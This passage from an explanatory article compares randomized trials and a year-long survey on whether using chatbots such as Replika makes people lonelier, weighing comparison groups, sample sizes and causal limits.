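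The control group kept using AI as usual, which could include personal conversations, so the experiment measures the effect of being asked to have more of them. The MIT trial lacked even this comparison, and this experiment's result makes it harder to attribute the slight average fall in loneliness in the MIT trial to the chatbot, especially among people assigned personal topics.

The researchers' pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), gives reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking through a problem with a chatbot might help people cope and then reconnect with others, but it might also encourage them to dwell on the problem or give them a comfortable alternative to company. The results fit the case for harm. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to call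 a friend or go out to dinner.

But the experiment can't show that the AI caused the rumination, because the control group had no comparable daily task. People asked to write about their worries in a diary every day might also dwell on them. Being told to confide in a machine could remind people that they have nobody else to confide in. The researchers didn't see the conversations and relied on participants' own reports of how many days they took part, so it's hard to tell which kinds of conversation or how much use was harmful.

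### Comparing a chatbot with a person, a journal or a game

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students in one group each texted another first-year student they didn't know, those in the second chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and those in the control group wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

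Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students in both the peer and chatbot groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, so the difference doesn't seem to come from how much they wrote.

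Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy doesn't seem to explain the difference either. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else, which a chatbot gives them no real chance to do. A simpler explanation is that students in the peer group had a new acquaintance on campus, which may make them feel less lonely whatever the two text about. Metko, who summarized the study for the newsletter BrainPost, notes that the pairs met in person at the beginning.

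The comparison of the chatbot Sam with journaling is more relevant to the dispute over the MIT trial, and it gives no evidence that Sam made students lonelier. Chatting with Sam reduced negative mood more than journaling did. Li and colleagues warn against taking the study as evidence that chatbots are harmful.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also compared a chatbot with another solitary activity. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and checked daily screenshots to confirm that they did. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships.

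After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game group. The averages were about 1.9 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the difference was no longer significant by day 21. Replika may have made people keener to see their friends, which would be a good sign, or made them feel the lack of friends more, which would be a bad one, but the study's questions can't distinguish the two.

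Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on a separate measure of social health. This is a reason to be cautious about users' own accounts of what a chatbot has done for them.

Both studies are too small to rule out the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. With around 78 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the effect Zhao and colleagues found. Li and colleagues had about 100 students in each group, which made their study only slightly more sensitive.

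### Following the same people for a year

None of these experiments assigned an activity for longer than a month. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the twelve-month survey mentioned in the previous section. Folk and Dunn asked more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries every four months about their loneliness and their use of chatbots for social purposes such as advice or companionship.

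The results depend on the measure of loneliness. Loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The broader measure is more stable, so a small effect of chatbot use might take more than four months to appear in it.

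Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small and similar in size, and cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral".

Repeated surveys can measure chatbot use before the outcome. They can also compare people with their own earlier answers, which removes the influence of lasting differences between people, such as shyness. Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup. Chatbot use did not increase after these events, PsyPost reported, so they are a less likely explanation for the link.

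Surveys can't rule out causes that nobody asked about, such as a worsening illness or a switch to working from home. They can also give the wrong order of events. Someone whose friendships are fading may turn to a chatbot months before they would describe themselves as isolated, so the chatbot use would seem to have come first. Changes within the same four months are even harder to put in order. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

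### Why the results differ

The experiments compared chatbot use with different things, so their results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The table shows loneliness in the group that used AI more, relative to each comparison group.

| Study | Group that used AI more | Comparison group | Length | Loneliness with more AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Usual use after a one-day break | No AI assistants | 14 days | Higher |
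| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversation | Usual behavior, including usual AI use | 28 days | Higher |
| Li and colleagues | Daily chat with a supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | 14 days | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | Daily chat with a supportive chatbot | Texting another student | 14 days | Higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes of Replika a day | Ten minutes of word games a day | 21 days | No significant difference |

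If chatbots make people lonelier by taking time away from others, comparing them with another solitary activity will miss much of the harm, because ten minutes of Wordle leaves no more time for other people than ten minutes of Replika. The American and French experiments compared AI use with ordinary life or life without AI, so their results would include the effect of lost time. But they were much larger, and sample size alone could explain why only they found a difference between using AI more and using it less. A large trial with both a word-game group and a group with no assigned task could distinguish between these explanations.

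Whether people use a chatbot as a companion or an assistant does not explain these findings well. People who used chatbots more were lonelier, both among Americans who mostly wanted practical help and among French adults asked to talk about their feelings. The two studies that found no significant difference in loneliness between chatbot use and a solitary activity both used chatbots designed to be friendly company.

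Assigned use may also have different effects from habitual use. People who choose to use a chatbot can open it when nobody else is awake, while participants in an experiment have to use it every day. Four weeks after the study, only 22% of the participants assigned to Replika who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% for the word games. This kind of experiment provides little evidence about people who seek out a companion and become attached to it. Zhao and colleagues studied people with established habits, but giving up a habit is not simply the reverse of starting one. Someone who loses access to AI may make a special effort to see friends for two weeks but not keep it up for a year.

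The results also depend on when participants are asked about their loneliness. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people felt less lonely immediately after each daily session, but the improvement generally shrank over the week. The French participants also found their AI conversations pleasant, yet were lonelier than the control group after four weeks. Conversations with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening but increase it over a month if they replace time with friends.

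However, longer use does not always go with worse results. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely college students in China. After one, three and five months, loneliness had fallen more among students who used Replika than among those who relied on standard psychological support activities. People this lonely may have little company for a chatbot to replace. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, similarly suggests that an AI companion might help isolated older adults, even though first-year students, who were surrounded by potential friends, did not become less lonely.
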